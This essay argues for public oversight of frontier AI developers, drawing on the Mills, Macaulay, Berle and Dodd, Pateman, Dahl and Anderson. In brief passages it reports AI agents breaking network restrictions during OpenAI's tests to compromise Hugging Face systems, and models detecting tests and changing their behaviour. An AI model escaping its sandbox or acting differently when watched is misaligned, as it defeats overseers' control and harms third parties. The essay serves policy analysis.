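# Reasons for public oversight of private AI developers: protection against abuse and citizen participation

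## What public oversight is, and the two main reasons given for it

Public oversight of AI developers means that people outside an AI company examine its decisions on behalf of the public, and may also have the power to change them. A small number of private companies train the most capable AI systems. Their executives decide what to build, how much testing is enough and who may use the result, and these decisions affect many people who have no vote in the company and may never have used its products. There are two main arguments for public oversight. The first is that people need protection from whoever has power over them. The second is that citizens should take part in decisions this important because taking part is good in itself, or good for those who do it. James Mill and his son John Stuart Mill made similar arguments about voting and parliaments between 1820 and 1861, but it is far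 from obvious that these arguments also apply to software companies.

Oversight is external when the overseers neither work for the company nor answer to it. Regulators and courts qualify, but a company's own safety team does not, however good it is, and neither does a board whose members the chief executive can replace. An evaluator who depends on the company for the next contract is a doubtful case.

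### The companies and their decisions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, California's legislature used a quantity of computing instead. Its SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. A California Assembly analysis of the bill called these systems "the largest and most powerful." Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. Since any fixed number will become outdated, the act has a state department reconsider the definitions every year.

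Arguments about these companies tend to focus on a model's release, when customers or the public get access to it, but much has already been decided by then. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. Earlier, somebody chose which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and those choices can make the release almost inevitable.

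AI systems can cause damage even when a developer uses them only internally. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got past the network restrictions around OpenAI's internal training and security tests and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Oversight limited to products on sale would not have covered these agents.

Companies also write the rules their models follow, such as which requests to refuse. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. The draft forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's published rules contain a similar prohibition. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with the prohibition but note that it does not settle who gets to correct or shut down the models. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), companies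 that set rules on speech, visibility and opportunity in this way are in effect exercising public authority that the public never gave them.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

"Oversight" is a loose term. "Accountability" has a more precise meaning, at least as Mark Bovens defined it for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. The consequences need not be fines. Bovens avoided the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right, often by reporting to a parliament that can apply pressure. Some consequence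 must be possible, however, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

This rules out much of what companies offer. A published test report is transparency, which gives a forum information but does not oblige anyone in particular to read it or entitle anyone to an answer. A call for public comment, such as Microsoft's six-week comment period, is consultation. Bovens also treats consultation as separate, since it gathers opinions before a decision and involves no judgement afterwards.

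Accountability in Bovens's sense mostly looks back at decisions already made, which limits its use when an AI decision cannot be reversed. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Accountability can still have some effect beforehand, because people who expect to answer for a decision later tend to take more care over it, and a forum's powers can include a veto. However, Bovens uses "control" for a general power to give a company orders in advance, and accountability is only one form of control. People who want an outsider to be able to halt a release are asking for at least a veto.

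Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments and judged that the commitments met none of them. The companies choose what to disclose, no forum can make them justify it, and no outside body can impose consequences. These are one author's ratings, and Rost concedes that the commitments may fail simply because they are voluntary. California's SB 53 already fills part of this gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which they write themselves, and to comply with it or face civil penalties.

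Bovens also proposed three standards for judging accountability arrangements, which Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) turned into test questions in *Does Public Accountability Work?*. For popular control, the questions are whether elected bodies find out what the actor did and can get it to change course. For prevention of abuse, they are whether the forum can investigate, has any incentive to ask hard questions, and has sanctions that would deter abuse. For learning, they are whether the actor gets accurate feedback and acts on it.

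An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, people admit mistakes more readily when it is fairly safe to do so, but deterrence depends on their having something to fear. Popular control raises a separate problem for companies, because a private company has no place in the chain of delegation that Bovens describes until a legislature gives it one. That chain runs from voters to parliament to ministers to civil servants, each answerable to the one before.

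### Protection and participation

The protective rationale is that people subject to power need a check on it, because whoever holds unchecked power may abuse it. One such check is the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes John Stuart Mill's argument that giving every subject a share of political power forces rulers to take more people's interests into account. It also cites Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Politicians in such a country have a reason to notice hunger because they face voters and reporters. Another approach, which Bovens traces to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, is to have institutions check each other, so that a court or an audit office, whose staff may be unelected, can call the executive to account. Some philosophers object to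 domination as well as actual abuse. Domination is living under someone's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. These philosophers would therefore object to a company having unchecked power even if it meant well.

The participatory rationale is the argument that citizens should take part in decisions because taking part is valuable, whether or not it prevents harm. A wise and honest regulator that never let a company get away with abuse would satisfy someone who cared only about protection, but someone who held the participatory view would still object if citizens had played no part.

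There are several arguments for participation, and they require different evidence. The educative argument is that taking part makes people more capable and more public-spirited. The relational argument is that a society treats its members as equals only if they have a say in the decisions that govern them. The epistemic argument is that including more people, or more varied people, leads to better decisions.

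The epistemic argument is about results, so people who justify oversight as protection can use it too. The educative argument depends on a claim about cause and effect, and critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold the opposite view, that democratic politics makes people's characters and relationships worse. Evidence that they are right would not refute the relational argument, which concerns people's standing towards one another.

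### A model with ambiguous test results

A company might have to decide whether to release a new model after ambiguous safety tests. In most runs, the model refused dangerous requests and followed its instructions. In a few, it did something the testers cannot explain, and they disagree about whether it matters. More testing may not settle the disagreement because, as Rost notes, tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. Customers would benefit from the model, and a competitor may release a similar one first. The company can release the model, hold it back, or offer it to a few customers and watch what happens.

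The protective rationale calls for an overseer who can find a bad decision and stop it. The overseer needs to see the odd runs as well as the company's summary of them, and needs the skill to interpret them. The company must not be able to dismiss the overseer or stop their pay. Above all, there has to be some way to hold the release until the company has answered, and this is the requirement most clearly missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They make the same complaint about embedded evaluators, the outside assessors with employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

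The participatory rationale calls for citizens to share in the decision, though not necessarily through a referendum on every model. Part of what is unsettled in the example is technical, but part is how much risk people should bear, which people should bear it, and for what benefit. Citizens could settle the question of risk in advance with a general rule, through their legislature or a body of ordinary people chosen by lot, or they could take up the particular case.

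Oversight can meet either demand without meeting the other. A good inspector who blocks the release and tells the public the next morning has protected people without involving them. Citizens who spend a weekend discussing the model have taken part in something, but they protect no one if they can't see the test results and have no power over the outcome.

### Four questions for each argument

How much oversight either argument supports depends first on whether it applies to private companies. A company cannot jail or tax anyone, and people can decline to buy what it sells. This is a particular problem for the relational argument, because one line of reasoning in Niko Kolodny's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from the coercive force behind political decisions, which a software company lacks. But being able to decline a product gives less protection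 to third parties. During OpenAI's tests, for example, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the tests.

The argument for involving outsiders is that they are independent of the company, though insiders know more and know it earlier. At Toyota, any worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord, without being punished, and an AI company could give its researchers an equivalent. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. This one case is a reason to doubt that outsiders would hear in time when internal checks fail, though it does not prove that such checks always fail.

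The arguments differ more sharply on whether oversight needs ordinary citizens or only experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing, because governments struggle to keep up with the speed, specialization and secrecy of AI development. This may be enough to protect the public, just as airline passengers can be kept safe without inspecting the engines themselves. The educative and relational arguments require citizens to take part, because an expert cannot be educated or have a say on their behalf.

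The epistemic argument could count for or against consulting the public. Its best-known support is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and judges independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. The release example fits those conditions badly. Laypeople reading the same briefing on the odd test runs are hardly independent, and if each is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, then by the same mathematics the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong. John Dewey's reason for consulting the public seems to fit better. He thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need other people to tell them where the trouble is.

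Formal powers and friendly relations between overseers and the overseen are both poor evidence that oversight works. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Bovens and colleagues studied eight boards that oversaw Dutch public agencies and found that the boards had become "sparring partners" for the managers and tended to side with them against the ministry. The managers valued the boards' advice, so the boards did fairly well as a source of learning, but they did much less well by the other two standards.

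For the protective rationale, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. This is more informative than counting stops, because a high number of stops may mean either a vigilant supervisor or a careless company. The educative argument needs evidence about the participants before and after they take part. The relational argument depends on whether citizens had any real power over the decision, so the number of accidents prevented is irrelevant to it. A consultation that the company is free to ignore gives citizens no such power, even if everyone who takes part learns a great deal.

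## 1820 to 1861: voting as protection and as education

James Mill was a Scottish journalist and historian, and the main ally of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who thought laws should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. In 1820, when most people in Britain had no vote, he wrote the article "Government" for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The article defended elections purely as protection against rulers. It reached more readers through reprints, including James Mill's *Essays on Government, Jurisprudence, Liberty of the Press, Prisons and Prison Discipline* (1828). In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), his son John Stuart Mill gave a better version of that defence and added a different one, that public business educates the people who take part in it.

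### James Mill's case for a check

James Mill argues that because most of what people want takes labour to produce and there is not enough to go round, anyone stronger than his neighbour has a motive to take what the neighbour has made. People therefore combine to form a government, giving a few of their number the power to protect everyone. But these protectors have the same desires as other people and now have more strength. Mill therefore argues that the reasons for having a government are also reasons for having safeguards against it.

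Mill thought the whole community could, in one sense, hold such power safely, because it might harm itself by mistake but could never have an interest in doing so. However, it cannot assemble whenever there is business to do without keeping people from their work, and a crowd of that size cannot deliberate calmly. He noted that even the members of a benefit club, a small mutual insurance society, elect a committee and keep only general control over it. A king or an aristocracy can meet and decide easily, but Mill argued that they will use their power to take what they want from everyone else.

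Mill considered a reply that he associated with Thomas Hobbes. It held that a few hundred nobles can consume only so much, and a single king even less, so perhaps people should let their rulers take their fill and have what remains protected. Mill answered that rulers also want power, which he defined as security that other people will act as one wishes, and that nobody ever has enough of it. A ruler wants more people to obey, and to obey more exactly. Rewards produce some obedience but fear produces more, so unrestrained rulers will become cruel as well as greedy. As evidence, Mill cited slavery in the West Indies, where English gentlemen, whom his readers regarded as models of civilization, had treated slaves with terrible cruelty when little restrained them.

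James Mill argued that the community itself had to check its rulers and, since it could not assemble, had to do so through representatives. Admirers of the British constitution claimed that king, lords and commons kept each other in order, but Mill thought this was a fantasy, since any two of them would gain by combining against the third.

Mill set two requirements for representatives. They need enough power to overcome any opposition from the rulers, including a king and a House of Lords acting together. They also need to share the community's interests, or they will abuse their power in turn. To meet the second requirement, Mill proposed short terms in office rather than weaker representatives, who would be useless as a check. A representative who will soon be an ordinary subject again would suffer from bad laws for longer than he could profit from them. Voters could re-elect a good representative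 any number of times, and Mill thought they should, because experience would make the representative better at the work.

Mill considered punishment as another safeguard but rejected it. A court has to define an offence and prove that somebody committed it, and a ruler can do a great deal of damage in ways that a court can neither define as an offence nor prove.

### Who needs a vote

The voters' interests have to match the community's too, since a small electorate would choose representatives to serve itself. Mill supported this with arithmetic. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population votes and exploits everyone else. Each voter then has, on average, (1 − *p*)/*p* people to exploit. That is half a person if two-thirds vote (the case Mill worked through), one person if half vote, and nine if a tenth vote. Everyone gains from good government, so Mill expected that a majority of the population,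 unlike a small minority, would prefer it to the little they could each get by oppressing the rest.

Mill's argument did not require everyone to vote. He wrote that people whose interests are already included in someone else's "may be struck off without inconvenience." This covered children, whose parents would look after them, and women, nearly all of whom had a father or a husband. He thought it might also cover men under forty, because most older men have sons and care about them. It is not clear that he was recommending this age limit. In the essay he only supposes it to see what would happen, and Macaulay read the essay as a case for giving all adult men the vote. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* entry says he publicly advocated votes for male heads of household over forty.

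Mill could accept these exclusions because he saw the vote as a safeguard, and a safeguard can protect people who have no hand in operating it. As long as the check worked, he had no separate reason to care how many people took part. His mistake was the factual claim that men's interests include women's. That claim is hard to reconcile with his premise that people who hold unchecked power abuse it, which ought to apply to husbands too. William Thompson made a similar reply in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825), arguing that Mill's premises led to the widest possible franchise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill later called the passage the worst paragraph his father ever wrote.

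James Mill was much less willing to exclude the poor. He argued that a property qualification would either be high enough to create an aristocracy of wealth or too low to achieve anything. He also attacked a scheme that Lord Liverpool had defended in Parliament in 1793, in which landowners, merchants and the professions each had their own members so that no single interest would dominate. Mill objected that these groups would soon notice they could all profit at the expense of everyone outside them. If he was right, drawing overseers from varied backgrounds gives no protection when all of them would gain from the same abuse.

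Mill's opponents said that ordinary people misunderstood their own interests. He replied that people who act badly by mistake can learn, while those who profit from it have no reason to stop. He also warned readers to suspect anyone who called the public incapable and benefited from its exclusion, and compared such people to the clergy who had once kept the Bible from the laity. He then weakened his case by adding that the poor would in any case follow the advice of the "middle rank," the educated people just above them.

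### Macaulay's reply

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig who supported more moderate reform, reviewed the essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829. His review, later collected in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays* (1860), is very funny and often unfair, but several of its objections are serious.

Macaulay's main complaint was that Mill had considered only half of human nature. People want wealth and power, but they also want others to think well of them. Mill had acknowledged this in another essay in the same volume, writing that hardly anyone can bear strong enough disapproval. Macaulay used that admission to construct a mock proof that rulers never harm their subjects. He reasoned that harming people brings disapproval, that disapproval is painful to rulers, and that nobody does what is painful to himself. The conclusion is absurd, and Macaulay's point was that Mill had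 reached the opposite conclusion by the same method.

Macaulay also argued that history contradicted Mill's theory. Hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and he doubted that any of them had reduced his subjects to bare subsistence. Mill had conceded that the Danes, under an absolute king, were as well governed as any people in Europe, but he then declared that experience was divided and went back to reasoning from first principles. Macaulay thought this was backwards, because a single despot who did not plunder would disprove a theory implying that all despots do.

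Mill's remedy also fails if his premises are true. Once elected, the representatives become a small group with power, and Mill had said that such groups always act against everyone else. They could vote to extend their term from one year to ten. A rule that only a special convention could change the constitution would not help, because its members would face the same temptation. In Macaulay's view, fear of resistance and fear of disgrace are what restrain legislators, and they also restrain kings, though to a different degree.

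Mill had said that a community cannot have an interest in harming itself, but even if everyone votes, the majority governs. Macaulay asked his readers to imagine a thousand men with ten pounds each. If 990 of them robbed the other ten, they would get about two shillings apiece, so they would have little reason to do it. If those ten had a hundred thousand pounds each, the robbers would get about a thousand pounds apiece. Mill had counted the victims per voter but ignored how much the victims owned. Macaulay added that each generation has this sort of power over later ones and could use up what they would otherwise inherit.

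He also asked why women should not vote. He thought it no more reasonable to say that a woman's interest is included in her husband's than to say that a king's is included in his people's, which Mill would never have accepted. If English husbands treated their wives decently, he argued, it was because men enjoy affection and dislike their neighbours' contempt, motives that Mill had left out.

### What is left of the argument

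This refutes Mill's general law. Some rulers with very few formal limits have behaved tolerably, and short terms of office cannot be the only thing that keeps representatives honest. But Macaulay's own explanation of good behaviour supports much of Mill's case, because it also depends on checks, though not the ones Mill proposed. Fear of disgrace restrains a ruler only if people can find out what he has done, and fear of resistance only if they can do something about it. In a second article, in June 1829, Macaulay denied that he had defended monarchy and said he had only shown that Mill had failed to prove it bad.

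The June article answered a defence of Mill in the *Westminster Review*. Macaulay thought Bentham had written the defence, and quoted from it at length. The defender said that the King of Denmark, whatever his official title, behaved well because his people were strong enough to turn against him if he did not. He granted that some slave-drivers may have been kind, but thought it foolish to trust people with arbitrary power because of a few exceptions.

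This suggests a weaker premise that would support Mill's case better than his own does. Some people abuse unchecked power, others cannot reliably tell in advance who will, and the harm can be severe. That is enough to justify a check as a precaution, without assuming that every ruler will abuse power. How strong the check should be depends on how often abuse happens and what stops it, and Macaulay was right that such questions need evidence.

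The objection about majorities is harder to answer. Macaulay warned that in a crowded country with a few rich people and many poor ones, majority rule would mean repeated confiscation, and he looked to the twentieth century to show how America would turn out. Wide suffrage did not bring general ruin there. But Macaulay had drawn his forecast from Mill's principles, so its failure is further evidence against Mill's account of human nature and does not show that majorities are harmless. A majority can still mistreat a minority it has no reason to fear. Protection from power therefore also requires limits on the body that checks it, and Mill's essay provides only elections.

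According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mill answered Macaulay only indirectly, in an angry response to another critic, Sir James Mackintosh. In it, Mill insisted again that self-interest is the main motive of rulers and everyone else. John Stuart Mill thought his father should instead have said that he was writing an argument for parliamentary reform, not a scientific treatise.

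### Well-meaning rulers

John Stuart Mill's own argument for protection does not assume that rulers are greedy or intend harm. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he says that people's rights and interests are secure only when those people can defend them and are in the habit of doing so. If someone is absent, others are likely to overlook his interests, and even when they consider them, they see them differently than he would.

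Mill's example was the British Parliament, in which the working classes had no direct share. He believed that its members sincerely wished to do their duty by the workers and were, if anything, too indiscriminate in their generosity. Yet hardly any of them looked at labour questions from any side but the employer's, and he doubted that a single leading member of either House saw any merit in the strikers' case. Mill thought that workers were sometimes about as near the truth as their employers, though he did not claim that they were usually right. If they could make themselves heard in Parliament, he argued, it would have to debate strikes far less superficially.

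Macaulay's objections have little force against this argument, because a ruler who loves approval and fears disgrace may still fail to notice a problem he has never had. The argument also undermines James Mill's reason for excluding women from the vote, since an affectionate husband can misjudge his wife's interests just as a kindly Parliament misjudged those of workers. John Stuart Mill argued for women's suffrage later in the same book.

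Mill's historical evidence is weaker. He compared free states with despotic ones of the same period and found the free ones more prosperous and more just. His examples included the Greek cities and the Persian provinces, and Holland and England against France before the Revolution. But he chose the pairs himself, and prosperity may help produce free institutions as well as result from them. Other parts of the chapter are prejudice, such as his remarks about the envy and passivity of "Orientals" and southern Europeans.

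### Public duties as a school

Mill's other argument was that even a good despot would harm the people he ruled. He was answering the common claim that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill granted, for the sake of argument, that such a ruler existed, made good laws and appointed honest officials. The people would still have nothing to do except obey. He expected their minds to suffer, because few people take the trouble to think about a question when their thinking can have no effect. He also expected them to become more selfish, because he believed people stop caring about their country when they have no part in its affairs. He even thought that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it leaves people less able to resist whoever rules next.

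Mill thought most people's work did little to widen their outlook. It was routine, done for wages, and rarely led them to think about anyone beyond their own families. He argued that public duties could change this, and gave the examples of jury service and parish office, the unpaid local posts that fell to Englishmen of the lower middle class. He thought the men who had done these duties had a much wider range of ideas than those who had only copied documents or served in a shop. He valued the moral training more than the intellectual. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and apply a rule other than his own preferences, often beside people with more practice at it.

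Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer whom Mill admired, had made a similar argument about American juries in *Democracy in America* (1835). He described the jury as a free school that is always open, where citizens learn the law from judges and lawyers while using it to decide real cases. He was sure that juries benefited jurors, but not that they benefited litigants. Because these benefits are separate, juries could educate citizens while harming litigants through worse verdicts.

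Neither writer had much evidence that participation educated citizens. Mill pointed to Athens, where ordinary citizens sat in the assembly and the courts, and inferred their intelligence from the quality of the speeches that orators addressed to them. For England he relied on his own impression of men who had held local office, who may have been more capable to begin with. Testing this would have required comparing similar people who did and did not serve, and social scientists took up the question only much later.

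Voting every few years gives citizens little training. Mill's ideal was that every citizen should have a voice and, at least occasionally, be called on to perform some public function. Very few would sit in Parliament, so he expected most of the training to come from local bodies and offices, where many people could serve in turn.

The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions about how people should vote. James Mill wrote in favour of the secret ballot in 1830. A tenant can use his vote to protect himself if his landlord cannot see it. By 1861 Mill's son opposed secrecy in most elections, because he thought a voter holds his vote in trust for other people and should answer to them for how he uses it. The open ballot was supposed to make voters more public-spirited, but it also exposed them to pressure from landlords and employers.

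### Who acts and who watches

Both Mills wanted elected representatives to oversee the government, not run it. James Mill thought that an assembly could make laws and watch over their execution but could not carry them out. John Stuart Mill developed this into a distinction between controlling the business of government and doing it. He argued that administration is skilled work, and that when a large assembly tries to do it, inexperienced people overrule experienced ones. He also argued that when several hundred members have voted for an appointment that turns out badly, nobody in particular has to answer for it.

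In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill gives the assembly the job of making sure that the right people are in charge and then watching them. It makes their acts public, and it can demand a full explanation of anything that looks doubtful, condemn what they have done, and dismiss them if they abuse their trust. This is very close to the relation between an actor and a forum that Bovens later called accountability, with dismissal as the consequence. Mill also wanted the assembly to keep out of drafting laws. A small expert commission would write them, and Parliament could pass, reject or send back a bill, but not rewrite it clause by clause.

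The arrangement suits the protective argument well. People can judge whether an official has explained himself without being able to do his job, and the assembly can judge a decision more independently if it did not make it. The arrangement does much less to educate citizens. The few hundred members learn a great deal, and anyone who follows their debates may too, but most citizens only read about questions that others decide.

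### Plural voting

Mill also thought that better-educated citizens should have two or more votes. Nearly all other adults would have one, but he excluded anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, as well as people who paid no taxes or lived on parish relief. As there was no general test of education, he proposed to judge it by occupation, so that a foreman might have more votes than a labourer. Members of the professions and university graduates would also qualify for extra votes, and poor people who had educated themselves could earn them through a voluntary examination.

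John Stuart Mill wanted educated voters to have extra votes because he expected them to judge better on average. Like Macaulay, he also feared that manual workers, once they were the majority of voters, would pass laws for their own class alone, and he thought the extra votes would restrain them. But he held that the educated must never have so many votes that they could outvote everyone else and pass laws for their own class.

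This is hard to reconcile with what he says about education. Earlier in the book he writes that freedom has its full effect on a person's character only when that person is, or expects to become, "a citizen as fully privileged as any other." A labourer with one vote beside an employer with three is not as fully privileged. Mill could answer that the examination gives the labourer something to look forward to, but in 1861 someone who worked long hours and had little schooling would have had little chance of passing it. The literacy test creates a similar difficulty, because it excludes the least educated people from an institution that is supposed to educate them. Mill thought that society had a duty to teach everyone to read before it gave everyone a vote. That may be a fair criticism of society, but illiterate people would have had no vote in the meantime.

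Plural voting makes more sense if the aim is good decisions or protection from one class. Even then, it assumes that educated people will notice the interests of the uneducated. Mill's own account of Parliament and the strikers suggests that they often will not.

### What each argument asks of an overseer

To protect people from abuse, an overseer has to be independent of those it watches and strong enough to overcome their resistance. James Mill would add that its members must not profit from the abuses they are supposed to prevent, and that they should be easy to replace. John Stuart Mill would want them to be able to demand explanations in public and remove officials who abuse their trust. He would also want the people at risk to have their own voice, because even an honest overseer may not see what is wrong. A few hundred representatives could protect millions of people, provided those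 people can choose and dismiss them.

Education requires many more people to take part, and to do so repeatedly. An assembly of six hundred fully trains only its six hundred members, however well it controls the government. Participation also has to affect decisions, since Mill thought that hardly anyone thinks seriously about a question without the prospect of some practical result. He imagined a despot who allows a free press and an elected council but keeps the final decision for himself. Mill thought this would remove much of the harm of despotism, but the citizens would know that the ruler could take back their freedom. Sooner or later the council would oppose him, and he would have to give way or suppress it.

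The two sets of demands conflict over how long anyone should serve. James Mill wanted voters to keep re-electing good representatives because experience made them better at the job. If the purpose is education, there is a reason to replace an experienced member with someone who has never served. A jury avoids some of the difficulty by pairing beginners with a judge who knows the law, though the jurors may simply defer to the judge.

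## 1932 to 2020: from governing states to governing companies

By the early 1930s, American lawyers were asking the same things about companies that the two Mills had asked about governments. A few hundred large corporations had come to dominate industry, and their owners no longer ran them. Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, and the economist Gardiner Means described this change in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means observed that stockholders had become passive and had no real power except to sell their shares.

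### Whom managers serve

Berle wanted the law to make managers answer to these absent owners. In a 1931 article, quoted in Corporations and Health Watch's *Should Corporations Serve Shareholders or Society?* (2011), he argued that managers may use their powers only for the benefit of the shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard disagreed in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932).

Dodd also wanted to stop managers from enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense. But he thought the law permits business mainly because it serves the community, so a business is "private property only in a qualified sense." Railroads already had to charge reasonable rates and treat all customers alike, even when they could have earned more by favouring some. Dodd expected the public to demand more of other companies too, especially in how they treated their workers. He thought shareholders who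 had never seen the factory were unlikely to develop a sense of public duty, so he looked to the managers for it. His example was Owen D. Young of General Electric, who considered himself a trustee for more than fifty thousand stockholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public.

Dodd acknowledged weaknesses in this idea. He noted that if managers represent only the investors, everyone else needs some other protector, so managers who want to keep their powers have a motive to present themselves as guardians of everybody. He also conceded that serving groups with conflicting interests might be impossible, and might give managers "dangerous powers." His legal claim was only that the law should not forbid managers to try.

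In his reply, Berle (1932) agreed with much of the theory. He wrote that the people in control of large companies functioned "more as princes and ministers than as promoters or merchants." But he argued that they did not see themselves that way, their lawyers did not advise them accordingly, and nothing forced them to act the part. If courts relaxed managers' duty to shareholders before an enforceable duty to someone else existed, managers would in practice answer to nobody. Berle thought such power might be unsafe even in benevolent hands.

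He also treated shareholders as a rough substitute for the public, because he thought that at least half the population depended on corporate securities. He counted the five to eight million shareholders as well as bondholders, people with life insurance or savings accounts, and all their families.

Berle had the better argument about checks on managers. If managers owe a duty to everyone and nobody can enforce it, they can justify almost any decision by naming a group that gains from it. But his remedy protects people only as investors. A family living beside a factory gains nothing from the managers' loyalty to shareholders if the shareholders profit from the smoke. In 1954 Berle conceded that the law had moved toward Dodd's position, at least for the time being. But the law only permitted managers to consider the neighbours, which is much weaker than a duty the neighbours could enforce.

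Neither man proposed letting workers or the public vote on what a company did. Berle and Means rejected industrial democracy, the idea that workers should share in governing firms, as *The Rejection of Industrial Democracy by Berle and Means* recounts. Political theorists made the case for voting several decades later.

### Pateman and the workplace as a school

In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the British political theorist Carole Pateman argued against writers such as Joseph Schumpeter and, in his early work, Robert Dahl, who had described democracy mainly as competition between leaders for votes. Surveys after the Second World War had found that many citizens knew little about politics and took little part in it, and that the least active were often the least attached to democratic values. Some theorists concluded that a degree of apathy was healthy. Pateman replied that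 apathy was learned and not a fixed trait. She argued that people who spend their lives taking orders learn that their opinions make no difference, and they carry this lesson into politics.

Her remedy extended John Stuart Mill's educative argument to industry and also drew on Rousseau and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole. Most adults spend far more time at work than they could on a jury or a parish council, and work constantly raises questions that affect a whole group. Pateman expected workers who helped settle those questions to gain political efficacy, the sense that their actions can influence public decisions, and then to take more part in politics. Workplaces also bring together people with different political views. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports that over 60% of American workers have colleagues who do not share their political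 affiliation.

Pateman used the term pseudo-participation for cases where a manager holds a meeting to win acceptance for a decision already made, and she did not count these as real participation. In partial participation, workers can influence a decision but management keeps the final say. Full participation gives every member of the group equal power over the outcome. She also separated everyday matters, such as how a team divides its tasks, from decisions about the whole enterprise, such as investment. She thought even partial participation in everyday matters could build people's confidence, but she did not regard a firm as democratic unless its workers could also decide the larger questions.

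### Dahl's argument from the state to the firm

By 1985 Dahl had become an advocate of workplace democracy. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy*, he argued that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in the firm. He began by asking when the members of an association that has to make decisions binding on them have a right to make those decisions democratically.

Dahl's answer rested on several assumptions. Each member's good deserves equal consideration, and an adult is normally the best judge of their own interests. The members are, on the whole, competent to decide which questions to settle themselves and which to leave to experts. Only people who will have to obey a binding decision should make it, since outsiders could impose burdens they will never carry. If all this is true, no member or group of members has a special claim to rule the rest. Dahl concluded that all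 members should have equal votes, adequate chances to speak and to learn about the issues, and final control over the agenda.

Most people who believe in democracy accept these assumptions for a country or a town, and Dahl argued that they also hold for a company. Managers decide when people work, what they do and how much they earn, and employees have to comply or face dismissal. Employees understand their own interests as well at work as in the voting booth. They may not be able to run a large company, but they only need to be able to choose the people who will. Dahl pointed out that shareholders already have the right to choose directors, and that employees are hardly less qualified, because they see the company every day.

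He therefore proposed that the people who work in a firm should own it collectively and govern it with one vote each. His case did not rest on the educative argument, because if employees have a right to govern the firm, they have it whether or not exercising it improves them. He was also cautious about whether voting at work would change anyone's character.

By Dahl's argument, people who support elections for a town council but not for a company have to name a relevant difference between the two. Such a difference may exist, and critics have proposed at least three.

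### Leaving, owning and coercing

Dahl argued that employees' freedom to resign does not justify denying them a vote, just as residents' freedom to leave a town does not entitle its mayor to abolish elections. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson went further in *Private Government* (2017), arguing that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private when those who take the orders have no say in how it works and no standing to demand an explanation. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments.

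Anderson thought defenders of employers greatly underestimated how much workers lose by quitting. An American who resigns may lose health insurance along with the salary, and usually cannot claim unemployment benefits without showing good cause. Some employees have signed agreements not to work for a competitor. Workers who find another job usually have a boss with much the same powers. Anderson compared the claim that workers are free because they can resign to the claim that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

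The economist Tyler Cowen, in a comment in the same book, doubted that employers have as much power as Anderson claimed. He thought that companies compete for staff partly by offering pleasant conditions, and that some of the rules Anderson disliked protect workers from each other. But competition gives little protection to a warehouse worker in a town with one large employer. It gives much more to a well-known AI researcher with offers from several laboratories, so Anderson's argument is weakest for some of the employees who build frontier models. Anderson did not insist on full control by workers. She also discussed legal rights for employees and pointed to Germany, where employees elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than two thousand workers, although a chair from the shareholders' side can break a tie.

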